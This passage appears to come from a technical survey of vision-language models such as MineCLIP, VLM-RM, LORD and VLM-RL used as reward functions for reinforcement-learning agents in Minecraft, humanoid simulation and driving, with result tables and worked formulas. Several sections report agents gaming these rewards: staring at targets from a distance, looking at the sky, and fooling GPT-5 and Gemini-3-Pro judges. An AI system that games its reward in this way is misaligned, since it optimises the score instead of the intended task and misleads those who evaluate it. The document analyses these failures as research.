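The hand-designed dense rewards used exact information from the simulator. For hunting a cow, the agent received a reward of 5 for each valid hit, 200 for the kill, and a bonus for getting closer to the cow than before. On the programmatic tasks, agents trained with MineCLIP also received a reward for success, so comparing them with agents trained on the sparse reward is the fair test of what the text score adds. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

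| Task | MineCLIP, ordered frames | MineCLIP, averaged frames | Hand-designed dense | Sparse | Off-the-shelf CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
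| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a nether portal | 37.4 | 89.8 | – | – | 26.3 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4 | 54.3 | – | – | 9.9 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 | 88.1 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 | 98.8 | – | – | 0.0 |

Across the eight programmatic tasks, the version with ordered frames averaged 37%, the hand-designed reward 45% and the sparse reward 7%. The text score clearly helped agents that would otherwise have had only the success signal. Fan and colleagues call it comparable to the hand-designed rewards because a paired test found no significant difference (p = 0.40). But with only eight tasks and results that varied widely between runs (by 37 points for milking a cow), the test could easily have missed a real difference. On both sheep tasks, the hand-designed reward did more than four times as well.

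Off-the-shelf CLIP did worse than the sparse reward alone, which was enough to beat the spider in almost half of the episodes. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP gave misleading scores because Minecraft's blocky animals look so unlike real ones. However, whether MineCLIP outperforms CLIP may depend on how the reward is calculated. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used MineCLIP's raw score for the goal text and found that ordinary CLIP did better on three of four Minecraft tasks.

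### Agreement with human judges

MineCLIP supplied both the reward and the success rates for the four creative tasks, so an agent that had learned to exploit a mistake in the model would count as successful. Fan and colleagues therefore checked MineCLIP against human judgment by having people pick out 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each task. They averaged MineCLIP's reward over each episode and used a clustering algorithm to find the cut-off between high and low averages.

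They report agreement as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier. The version with ordered frames scored between 97.4 and 100 on all four tasks. Off-the-shelf CLIP scored 98.4 for finding an ocean and 80.6 for digging a hole, but only 48.7 for the portal and 54.1 for the carpet, both below the 66.7 that calling every episode a success would have scored.

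Agreement was lower on tasks with more complicated results. On YouTube clips, MineCLIP scored 95.9 for riding a minecart and 91.4 for building a fence, but 78.7 for building a farm and 63.7 for building a house. Because these tests use fixed recordings, they don't rule out reward hacking.

Other researchers used MineCLIP to evaluate agents. *STEVE-1* (2023) did so for instructions that were impractical to test with a program. MineCLIP did less well on the wider range of tasks in *MCU* (2023), which had 20 expert players assess 500 recordings of 60 tasks. A generative VLM matched the players' judgements much better than MineCLIP did, with an average agreement of 91.5%.

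### What in-domain video buys and costs

Training on Minecraft videos also produced a better image encoder for the policy. When Fan and colleagues changed the terrain, weather and lighting, the success rate at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to 55.9% for agents with this encoder. It fell from 72.7% to 16.7% for agents that used CLIP's original encoder and had learned by imitation.

An agent could also use the MineCLIP reward to learn a new task from a new sentence, but only if it already had related skills. An agent trained on the twelve tasks succeeded at hunting a pig 1.3% of the time at first, and 46.0% of the time after further training with the reward. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward for the same amount of practice stayed at 0%.

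*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) objects that fine-tuning on domain data often requires a lot of computation. MineCLIP was trained on eight GPUs for only two passes over the data, or about 2,500 updates in batches of 512. Running a model with 150 million parameters at every step of reinforcement learning is more computationally demanding. Fan and colleagues reduced this computation by storing the frame embeddings, so that each new clip requires encoding only one new frame.

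The videos are harder to replace, because few activities have 33 years of narrated footage online. The narration also often has little to do with the picture. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) noticed that agents trained with the official MineCLIP to hunt chickens tended to look at the sky, apparently because the sky scored highly. They blame mismatched clips and transcripts. Fan and colleagues had not released their exact training set, so Jiang and colleagues built a new one of the same size. They transcribed the audio again, cut clips at scene changes, and kept the clips that best matched their text and showed the named object at a large size. Retraining the same network on this data raised success at hunting chickens from 0% to 15.3%.

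The last filter, for object size, improved success at hunting cows but made the model slightly worse at finding the right text for a video. Better matching of videos and texts therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward.

### Agents that stare from a distance

A MineCLIP score rises when a cow comes into view but doesn't reliably keep rising as the agent approaches, so an agent can collect a lot of reward by watching the cow from a distance. This matters little for milking a cow, which takes only one interaction, and the official MineCLIP reached 84.1% on that task in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Hunting is harder because the animal runs away after the first hit and the agent has to chase it.

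Jiang and colleagues changed the training of the model so that its score depends on how large the target appears. Their version, CLIP4MC, estimates the share a of the frame that the named object covers. If a is below a threshold τ, the training program replaces the matching clip with a random one with probability

P_swap = 0.5 × (1 − a/τ)

An object that covers a quarter of the threshold area gives a probability of 0.375. The model learns to score clips lower when the target is small. In 5,000 steps of cow hunting, the correlation between the cow's apparent size and the reward was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the official MineCLIP.

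*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) computes a different reward from MineCLIP without changing its weights. The method extracts an embedding for each patch of the image and compares it with the target's name and a list of other Minecraft objects to map where the target is. The "focal reward" is the average of this map, with the centre of the view weighted most heavily, so it increases when the agent gets closer to the target and aims at it. The agent also receives a reward for success.

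The table shows success rates in percent. The two studies used different settings, so only columns from the same study are directly comparable.

| Animal hunted | Official MineCLIP, Jiang and colleagues | Same network, cleaned videos | CLIP4MC | Official MineCLIP, Jiang and Lu | Focal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 | 5.3 | 68.8 |
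| Pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 | 2.3 | 58.3 |
| Chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 29.5 |

Both studies obtained far lower success rates for cow hunting with the official MineCLIP than the 83.5% reported in the original paper. They used longer goal texts and different training settings, but neither study isolates the cause of the lower rates. The original figure therefore does not reliably predict how well the reward will work in another set-up.

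The focal reward is accurate because it ignores the verb, so "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" produce the same map and only the success signal distinguishes them. Some tasks, such as building a house, have no obvious target object. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that their method gives up some of MineCLIP's generality for better results on tasks with a clear target.

Other groups kept MineCLIP's score but changed how the agent earns reward from it. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) gives reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode, so the agent soon stops earning reward for staring. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses the DIRECT formula with 31 alternative texts and adds a separate reward for approaching the target, using the distance reported by the simulator. In *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) get a sense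 of distance from pixels alone. They zoom into each region of a frame in 16 steps, as if the agent were walking there, and score the artificial clip with MineCLIP. The agent earns extra reward when promising regions are near the centre of its view. With this reward and a new method for planning ahead, their agent's success rate at shearing sheep was 54.3%, compared with 25.1% for DreamerV3, a strong general-purpose agent.

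### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, MineCLIP was a reference point for methods that avoid training on Minecraft videos from the internet. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded play without rewards to train a world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue. A general video-language model then helps convert the task text into a goal state inside the world model, and the agent earns more reward the fewer steps it is predicted to be from that state. The predicted number of steps measures progress more directly than visual similarity does. On three of five Minecraft tasks, FOUNDER's agents matched or beat agents trained on the same kind of recordings with MineCLIP rewards.

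Other recent agents rely on different signals. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), the agents Dreamer V3 and V4 still need hand-designed rewards, and Pan-4B needs 2,000 hours of play labelled with an expert's actions. The paper's agent, Mirror, instead follows a plan that a video model generates, and learns from its attempts which actions produce the planned frames. In 2022, Fan and colleagues listed defeating the Ender dragon, which counts as beating the game, among MineDojo's moonshot goals. A team of AI agents has since beaten Minecraft (*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026).

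## One sentence per task for a simulated humanoid with VLM-RM

MineCLIP depended on 33 years of narrated gameplay, and ZSRM on captions generated for one simulated table. For VLM-RM (vision-language model as reward model), Rocamonde and colleagues used the published CLIP model without further training. They wrote one sentence per task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and used the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the sentence and each image as the reward. A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses this way, including the splits and the lotus position, for which the simulator has no built-in reward.

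### From stored steps to scored steps

As the agent acts in the simulator, the program collects its steps in a buffer until there are enough to score, 3,200 in the humanoid experiments. It then renders their states as images and runs the images through CLIP's image encoder as one batch. Finally, it adds the cosine reward to each step and moves the steps to a replay buffer, from which the learning algorithm draws its training examples.

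Because rewards arrive late, the learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps taken by an earlier version of the policy. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid with soft actor-critic (SAC), which suits continuous actions such as joint forces. For CartPole, where the only choice is to push left or right, they used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each available action. The humanoid trained for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, so CLIP scored about 10 million images per run. Four GPUs shared the rendering and encoding.

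The images served only to compute the reward, and the policy learned from the stored states (see the first section). The networks described for the two simpler tasks are consistent with this, since they have two layers of 64 or 256 units and no layers for processing images. The policy therefore controlled the humanoid using the simulator's exact readings of its body.

### What a baseline text removes

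A picture of a kneeling robot also shows the floor, the background and the robot's colour, all of which affect the embedding. Rocamonde and colleagues propose reducing their influence with goal-baseline regularisation, which uses a neutral description of the scene as a baseline text. For every humanoid task, the baseline text was "a humanoid robot".

Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal text, the baseline text and the image, each scaled to length 1. Let L be the straight line through b and g, and let p be the point on L closest to s. The reward is

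R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α p + (1 − α) s − g‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the regularisation. The effect of α is easier to see after splitting the image embedding into p and a remainder e = s − p, which is perpendicular to the line. The expression inside the norm is then (p − g) + (1 − α) e. Its two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖p − g‖² − ½ (1 − α)² ‖e‖²

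With α = 0 the reward is 1 − ½ ‖s − g‖², which equals the cosine similarity s · g for embeddings of length 1. With α = 1 the remainder drops out, and the reward depends only on the position along the line from baseline to goal. With α = 0.5 the remainder keeps a quarter of its weight.

Take g = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and two images with embeddings s₁ = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and s₂ = (0.3, 0.38, 0.875). The direction from baseline to goal is g − b = (0.2, −0.6, 0), with squared length 0.4. An image's position along it, as a fraction of the way from b to g, is

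t = (s − b) · (g − b) / ‖g − b‖²

For s₁ the numerator is −0.04 + 0.072 = 0.032, and for s₂ it is −0.1 + 0.132 = 0.032. Both images therefore project to the same point, p = (0.816, 0.552, 0), which is 0.032 / 0.4 = 8% of the way to the goal.

| Image | α = 0 (plain cosine) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (full projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| s₂ | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Whether the two images deserve the same reward depends on why s₂ had the lower cosine. s₂ also matches the baseline text less well, with a cosine of 0.47 against 0.77 for s₁. If the cause is a darker floor or an odd reflection, the projection has removed noise. But if the robot has slid half out of the frame, or its body is twisted in a way that neither sentence describes, the projection has discarded relevant information, and the agent no longer loses reward for ending up in that state.

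With full projection, the reward depends on the image only through s · g − s · b, the same kind of difference that ZSRM uses to compare the goal text with an alternative. ZSRM converts this difference to 0 or 1, while VLM-RM keeps it as a graded score. In both methods, anything that lowers the two scores equally leaves the reward unchanged. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the direction from baseline to goal may miss something relevant, so they tune α, and they found most intermediate values better than 0 or 1. Tuning α requires a way to measure the reward's quality, which a user who has only a sentence may lack.

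### EPIC distance for tasks with a goal state

To compare values of α and sizes of CLIP without training a policy each time, Rocamonde and colleagues used the EPIC distance. It ignores differences that cannot change the best policy, such as doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping. EPIC first converts each reward function R into a standard form in which such shaping cancels:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, a, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

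The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and E is the average over them. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposed ones.

The formula becomes much simpler when both rewards depend only on the state reached. The two terms with γ cancel, and the standard form is the reward minus its average. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so ρ is just the correlation between the raw rewards. In a goal task, the true reward is 1 for images that show the goal and 0 for the rest, which gives

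ρ = √(q(1 − q)) × (m_goal − m_other) / σ

Here q is the share of images that show the goal, m_goal and m_other are the average CLIP scores of images that do and don't show it, and σ is the standard deviation of the score over all images. Suppose half of the images show the goal, m_goal is 0.30, m_other is 0.28, and σ is 0.02. Then ρ = 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.02 = 0.5, and the distance is also 0.5.

The result depends on which images are in the set. The humanoid images came from successive checkpoints of the best-scoring training run with the largest CLIP model, and one author labelled them. The test therefore measures how well an encoder separates the poses that this agent reached.

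### CartPole and MountainCar

Rocamonde and colleagues began with two standard control tasks that have a ground-truth reward. The goal text for CartPole was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". CLIP's score peaked at the upright position for every α, and the baseline text made little difference.

In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the hilltop, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. The simulator draws the hill as a bare line. With these images, CLIP's score peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped elsewhere, and the agent failed to learn. The researchers then rendered the scene with a mountain texture and a more realistic car. With these textures and a high α, the score rose roughly in line with the hill's height. Agents reached 100% success on both CartPole and the textured MountainCar for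 most values of α.

These results are weaker evidence about the sentence than they may appear. According to the appendix, after removing the rules that end an episode early, the researchers added a penalty for dropping the pole and a bonus for reaching the flag. These terms are presumably part of the true reward, which the researchers used for evaluation. If the agents also received them during training, they did not learn from the CLIP score alone.

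### Eight poses from eight sentences

The main experiment used Humanoid-v4, a standard simulated body with arms and legs. Every goal text began with "a humanoid robot", and the table shows how each one continued. Rocamonde and colleagues report that these were the first wordings they tried.

| Pose | Rest of the goal text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | seated down, meditating in the lotus position | 100% |
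| Standing up | standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | standing up, with both arms raised | 100% |
| Splits | practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | standing up with hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | standing up on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | standing up, with its arms crossed | 0% |

All eight results come from the plain cosine reward, with α = 0. Adding the baseline text to the three unsuccessful tasks made little difference at α = 0.2 and made the agents worse at higher values. Further changes to the wording and the training settings did not help much either.

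They suspect that standing on one leg is very hard or even impossible for this body because its feet are round. They attribute the other two failures to CLIP, since a robot with crossed arms or hands on its hips looks very similar to one that is just standing. This would also explain the intermediate result for hands on hips, because a reward for standing gets the agent most of the way to the right pose.

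Each 100% success rate comes from a single policy. For each task, the researchers trained four agents from different random seeds and evaluated only the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. This selection is fair because a user could do the same without labels. But the 100 evaluated episodes show only how consistently that policy performs, and a reader can't tell whether the other three runs also learned the pose. As the first section described, the only rater was an author, who counted an episode as successful if the robot held the pose for half of it.

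A robot can meet that criterion and still fall over. A reader commenting on *VLM RM Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, a post that introduced the work, noticed that the humanoids usually fell after reaching the pose. The reply attributes this to the learning algorithm, since the CLIP score typically drops when the robot falls and a steadier policy would have earned more reward. Starting with short episodes and lengthening them reduced the falls, but the researchers left this out to show that standard algorithms were enough. The discount factor of 0.95 may also have contributed, because it gives a reward 50 steps ahead only about 8% of the weight of an immediate one.

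The table gives no results from hand-designed rewards for comparison. Most of the poses had no such reward, which is why they were chosen. But Humanoid-v4 comes with a reward for standing up, based on the height of the body's centre of mass, and the paper doesn't report how an agent trained on it compares.

### Colours and camera angle

For the humanoid experiments, Rocamonde and colleagues changed the simulator's default colours for the robot and its surroundings to make them look more realistic. They also replaced the default camera, which follows the robot, with a fixed one pointing slightly downward. They measured the effect of both changes on the kneeling task.

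| Colours and textures | Camera | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | 91% |
| Realistic | Fixed, angled down | 100% |

The physics and the sentence were the same in all three rows, and changing only the colours raised success by 55 percentage points. This is probably because CLIP learned from web images, few of which look like a default simulator scene. In *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024), CLIP and two other models were similarly worse at matching videos with descriptions when the videos came from a simulated home than when comparable ones were filmed in real rooms. Better rendering is an easy fix in a simulator. A real robot's camera images may already look more like CLIP's training data, but its owner can't change the room's appearance for every task.

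The effect of the camera is less certain. The researchers did not test the fixed camera with the original colours, and the nine-point difference between the last two rows could come from variation between training runs. Other poses may also need different views. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid with a reward that combined the task's own reward with scores for how well videos matched a text. On a difficult sitting task, the two side cameras gave average returns of 659 and 724, compared with 528 and 452 for the other two, because the robot's distance from the chair is easier to see from the side. For running, the best camera was one of the two that did worse on sitting, so a user still has to choose a camera position as well as write a sentence.

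### Only the largest CLIP model taught kneeling

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models on the kneeling task. The smallest was RN50, from the original CLIP release. The others were ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14 from the OpenCLIP project, in increasing order of size. ViT-bigG-14 was then the largest public CLIP model.

The EPIC distance to the human labels fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. The baseline text reduced this distance further for all four models, especially the small ones. The success rate at kneeling, however, jumped from 0% for agents trained with any of the three smaller models to 100% for agents trained with ViT-bigG-14.

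A steady improvement in EPIC distance can produce such a jump because EPIC compares average scores over a fixed set of images, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the highest score it can reach. Suppose kneeling scores 0.30 on average and other poses 0.27, but one awkward crouch scores 0.31. The scores may correlate well with the labels, yet the best policy is to crouch. A slightly better encoder that gives the crouch 0.29 would barely change the EPIC distance, but the agent would learn to kneel instead. The image set, which came from an agent trained on the largest model, may not even contain the poses that fool a smaller one. In support of this account, *VLM RM Specifying Rewards with Natural Language* mentions that agents in early experiments with small CLIP models seemed to hack the reward, and that this behaviour disappeared with bigger models.

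The comparison covers only one pose, with two training runs per model. The researchers skipped the other poses because human evaluation was expensive, though they expected similar results. RN50 also differs from the other models in architecture and training data, so its failure isn't purely an effect of size. Still, the results suggest that one encoder's failure may be a poor predictor of how the next larger one will perform.

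### Retests on other humanoids

*Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing comparison for standing in an outside test of VLM-RM, using ViT-bigG-14, a different simulated humanoid and a different learning algorithm. The test measured performance by the true reward, the environment's own hand-designed formula based on how straight the humanoid holds its spine. An agent trained with the text "a person standing" earned an average true reward of 247, which is 86% of the 288 earned by an agent trained directly on the formula.

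For poses without a formula, Luo, He and colleagues paid 25 people unconnected to the research to watch one video per policy and judge whether it matched the text. A majority accepted the splits and the lotus position but not the kneeling, which had a success rate of 100% in the original study. The author's ratings in that study weren't necessarily too generous, because the body, the algorithm and the wording all differed, and each person saw a single video instead of 100 episodes. But the kneeling result shows that the original results may not carry over to a new set-up, even with the same encoder.

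The study also compares CLIP with a reward from a text-to-image generator. The program adds noise to a rendered frame, and the generator predicts that noise twice, once with the sentence and once without. The reward is largest when the sentence changes the prediction a lot, which tends to happen when the frame shows what the sentence describes. A second term favours natural-looking pictures. With this reward, most viewers accepted the kneeling humanoid, and Luo, He and colleagues also trained the humanoid to stand with its hands on its hips. This makes it more plausible that CLIP explains the earlier hands-on-hips failure, although the two humanoids have different bodies. On ten robot-arm tasks, where both methods also received a signal for success, the average success rate was 50.6% with the generator's reward and 25.0% with VLM-RM. *Preference VLM* (2025) likewise calls the plain cosine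 too coarse for fine manipulation, and later methods adjust the encoder or its score for such tasks.

All eight original poses are static, so a single image can show success. No single image can show running, and if one frame of a stride matches "running" best, the humanoid earns the most reward from the plain score by holding that pose. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a VLM-RM score to the task reward in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks with hand-designed rewards. The table gives average returns over three training runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

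| Task | Task reward only | Task reward plus CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 |
| Run | 648 | 15 |
| Stairs | 283 | 45 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 |
| Sit, simple | 822 | 294 |
| Sit, hard | 512 | 323 |
| Balance, simple | 257 | 654 |
| Balance, hard | 92 | 107 |

The CLIP score ruined running and badly hurt two of the other three moving tasks. It helped with standing and simple balancing but hurt both sitting tasks, so the difference between moving and static tasks is only part of the explanation. The test was somewhat unfavourable to VLM-RM. It used ViT-H-14, which had already failed at kneeling, and to save computation it relied on a separate network, trained on a sample of rendered episodes, to predict the CLIP scores. Still, the results illustrate the danger of adding a text score to a task reward without potential-based shaping, since the sum can have a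 different best policy.

Other researchers kept the CLIP score for the humanoid but relied on it for less of the learning. In *AnySkill*, a low-level controller first learns basic movements by imitation, and the CLIP score is used only to train a second policy that combines them. In *GROVE*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined image scores with constraints written by a language model, and reported 25.7% better task completion than earlier methods.

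### How the predictions about larger models have fared

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of the limitations they found. Later evidence partly supports this for size. Baumli and colleagues found that larger CLIP models gave better rewards in their virtual house. In ViSTa, model size and the number of frames were the most important factors when a model had to match a video with one of several sequences of actions. Size did not help when the candidate descriptions listed the same actions in different orders. The CLIP version in that test averaged its frame embeddings, so it could not represent order at any size. Larger CLIP models also remained close to chance at telling left from right (see the section on ZSRM).

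The paper also suggested video encoders as a way to go beyond static goals, but replacing the image encoder has not been enough on its own. When Luo, He and colleagues used ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP, in the VLM-RM formula, their humanoid walked sideways with a lopsided posture and earned a true reward of 26, compared with 275 for an agent trained on the true reward. A simulated dog froze in one pose. Luo, Zhang and colleagues had more success with ViCLIP by learning from comparisons between videos and reducing the text reward as the agent improved. Their agents reached 749 on running, compared with 648 from the task reward alone. A larger ViCLIP model did much better than a smaller one on running, but slightly worse on Slide.

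Generative VLMs have brought a clearer but unreliable improvement. Wybitul and colleagues tested three models in 2024, and only GPT-4o did better than trivially on sequences of actions. Its score for judging the order of actions fell by about half as the sequences grew to eight actions. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used a newer model, Qwen3-VL, without further training to weight a real robot's training examples by how much progress they showed. Success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 8% to 95%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. A version trained specifically to judge robot tasks raised success on all four tasks in the study.

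Rocamonde and colleagues saw little reward hacking with their largest model and concluded that the method was robust if the model was large enough. This prediction has held up worst, because robot policies found ways to fool GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro in later experiments with SOLE-R1. Their caution has held up better. They warned that a single sentence leaves more unsaid as tasks become more complex, and recommended monitoring the trained agents independently of the model that rewards them.

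## Describing both safe driving and collisions in text rewards for driving

No single image can represent safe driving the way one can represent a humanoid kneeling. A car keeping its lane on an empty road and a car waiting behind a bus are both driving safely, but the scenes look very different. A collision is easier to picture, so researchers working on driving have used undesired text, which describes what the car should avoid, either alone or together with a description of what it should do.

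### Rewarding scenes that don't look like a collision

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, used undesired text alone. For an observation o, their reward is

r(o) = 1 − cos(f(o), g("a collision is happening"))

so the car earns more the less the scene resembles a collision. They tested it in Highway-env, a simple simulator that shows a motorway from above, with each car as a coloured rectangle. The scene reached the reward function in one of three forms.

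| Form | Encoder | Input | Undesired text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | CLIP | one frame, centred on the agent's car | "White car collides with a blue car." |
| Video | S3D, trained on videos of everyday tasks | the latest 30 frames, or 2 seconds | "White car collides with a blue car." |
| Text | SentenceBERT, which compares sentences | a generated description of nearby traffic | "a collision is happening" |

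For the image and video versions, Ye and colleagues replaced the rectangles with pictures of cars and removed the background, because the encoders' training data probably contained nothing like the original graphics. For the text version, a program calculated the time to collision with each nearby vehicle from its distance and relative speed. It then generated a sentence giving the number of seconds until a collision, or stating that none was foreseeable within five seconds. This version uses no pixels, so its reward is state-based, with a sentence as an intermediate step.

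The policy used a table of the positions, speeds and headings of up to 33 vehicles to select when to change lane or speed. It did not receive the pictures either.

### How far LORD differs from a constant reward

Ye and colleagues compared LORD with two rewards that use no text. The hand-designed one, from an earlier method called GRAD, gives 0.2 per step for surviving and up to 0.8 more for speed. The other gives only a constant amount for surviving. They also tried the opposite of LORD, a reward for similarity to a text such as "White car drives safely."

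All agents trained in four-lane traffic. The table shows the number of tests, out of 17, in which the car went 30 time steps without a collision, first in the training conditions and then in two denser five-lane settings. The last column gives the average distance in the densest traffic.

| Reward | Four lanes | Five lanes, denser | Five lanes, densest | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and speed | 16 | 15 | 10 | 665 |
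| Constant | 17 | 15 | 9 | 424 |
| LORD, image | 17 | 15 | 11 | 578 |
| LORD, video | 17 | 15 | 14 | 600 |
| LORD, text | 17 | 16 | 10 | 493 |
| Safe-driving text, image | 12 | 8 | 5 | 527 |
| Safe-driving text, video | 17 | 13 | 10 | 520 |
| Safe-driving text, text | 17 | 13 | 4 | 306 |

LORD's lead over the constant reward ranged from zero to five tests out of 17. Even the largest gap, 14 against 9, could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14). Repeating tests on the same trained agents also doesn't show how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

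The two rewards are similar by construction. Cosines from these encoders stay in a narrow band, so 1 minus the cosine is always positive and changes little. In Highway-env, a collision ends the episode, and training episodes last up to 60 steps. If the reward is 0.75 on an open road and 0.65 in a crash, an agent that crashes halfway through loses 0.1 from the lower reward at the crash and 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 from the steps it misses. In this example, more than 99% of the incentive to avoid the crash comes from the rule that ends the episode, as in CartPole, and a constant reward provides the same incentive.

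The text score did change the driving slightly. In four-lane traffic, neither LORD's agents nor the constant-reward agent crashed, but LORD's agents drove 3% to 14% further.

The evidence is clearer for the safe-driving text. With images, its agent survived 8 tests in the denser traffic, compared with 15 for the constant reward, so the text made the agent worse. This supports the view that CLIP captures little of the meaning of "drives safely". But the comparison with LORD changes the survival bonus as well as the text. At a cosine of 0.25, the safe-driving reward is 0.25 per step and LORD's is 0.75, so LORD's survival bonus is three times as large. Adding 0.5 per step to only the safe-driving reward would have equalized the bonus and isolated the effect of the wording.

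GRAD's agent drove much further than LORD's in four-lane traffic (930 metres against 630 to 694) because it is rewarded for speed. When Ye and colleagues added the speed reward to the text version of LORD, the distance rose to 926 metres, with 16 successes out of 17. In the densest traffic, this combination did slightly better than GRAD, with 11 successes and 716 metres.

The slowest speed an agent could aim for in Highway-env was 20 metres per second, so no agent could avoid collisions by parking. In a simulator where the car can stop, LORD's reward does not encourage it to move.

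### Subtracting one similarity from the other

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, added a description of the desired scene. (VLM-RL is a different method from VLM-RM, the humanoid study.) They used CARLA, a realistic 3D driving simulator, and the largest CLIP model from the humanoid experiments, ViT-bigG-14, without further training. The reward is

r = α cos(v, w_des) − β cos(v, w_und), with α + β = 1

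Here v is the image embedding. The desired text, with embedding w_des, is "the road is clear with no car accidents". The undesired text, with embedding w_und, is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Both weights are 0.5.

As in ZSRM and the full projection in VLM-RM, anything that changes both cosine similarities by the same amount cancels out. The invented scores below are for two scenes, each under two kinds of lighting. Brighter light makes the picture look more like a photograph of a road, which adds 0.04 to both similarities.

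| Scene | Lighting | Desired text | Undesired text | Difference × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | dim | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.010 |
| Clear road | bright | 0.28 | 0.30 | −0.010 |
| About to crash | dim | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.025 |
| About to crash | bright | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.025 |

The desired text alone would rank the bright near-crash (0.26) above the dim clear road (0.24). LORD's formula, which uses only the undesired text, would rank the dim near-crash (0.73) above the bright clear road (0.70). Subtracting the undesired text's cosine from the desired text's ranks all four correctly. If a change in appearance adds c to both cosines, it adds (α − β)c to the reward, which is zero only when the weights are equal. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the brighter light would add 0.016 to the reward, almost as much as the 0.017 gap between a clear road and a near-crash in the same light.

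The subtraction can also remove information the agent needs. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for three accidents. When the car hit the vehicle ahead, the desired similarity fell and the undesired one rose, as intended. In a side collision, the desired similarity barely moved, but the undesired one peaked, which lowered the reward. When the car left the road, both similarities fell and their difference stayed roughly flat, so the agent received almost no penalty. Neither text describes leaving the road. Huang and colleagues also prove that maximising the reward leads to desired behaviour and away from undesired behaviour, but the proof assumes that the embeddings accurately capture the scene, which they did not in the off-road case.

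### The text score sets a target speed

VLM-RL doesn't pay the text score to the agent directly. It first rescales the score to run from 0 to 1, with everything at or below −0.03 becoming 0 and everything at or above 0 becoming 1. Huang and colleagues chose this range by experiment. The rescaled score u then sets a target speed, and the car earns more the closer its speed v is to the target:

v_target = u × v_max

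r_speed = 1 − |v − v_target| / v_max

Three further factors, each between 0 and 1, measure how close the car is to the lane centre, how well its heading matches the road, and how steadily it holds its position in the lane. The program multiplies all four:

r = r_speed × f_centre × f_angle × f_stability

A separate reward for completing the task comes on top.

In the example, the clear road has u = 0.67 and the near-crash has u = 0.17. If the maximum speed is 30 km/h, the target speeds are 20 and 5 km/h. A car travelling at 20 km/h in the middle of its lane earns a reward of 1 on the clear road and 0.5 just before the crash, where it would earn more by braking.

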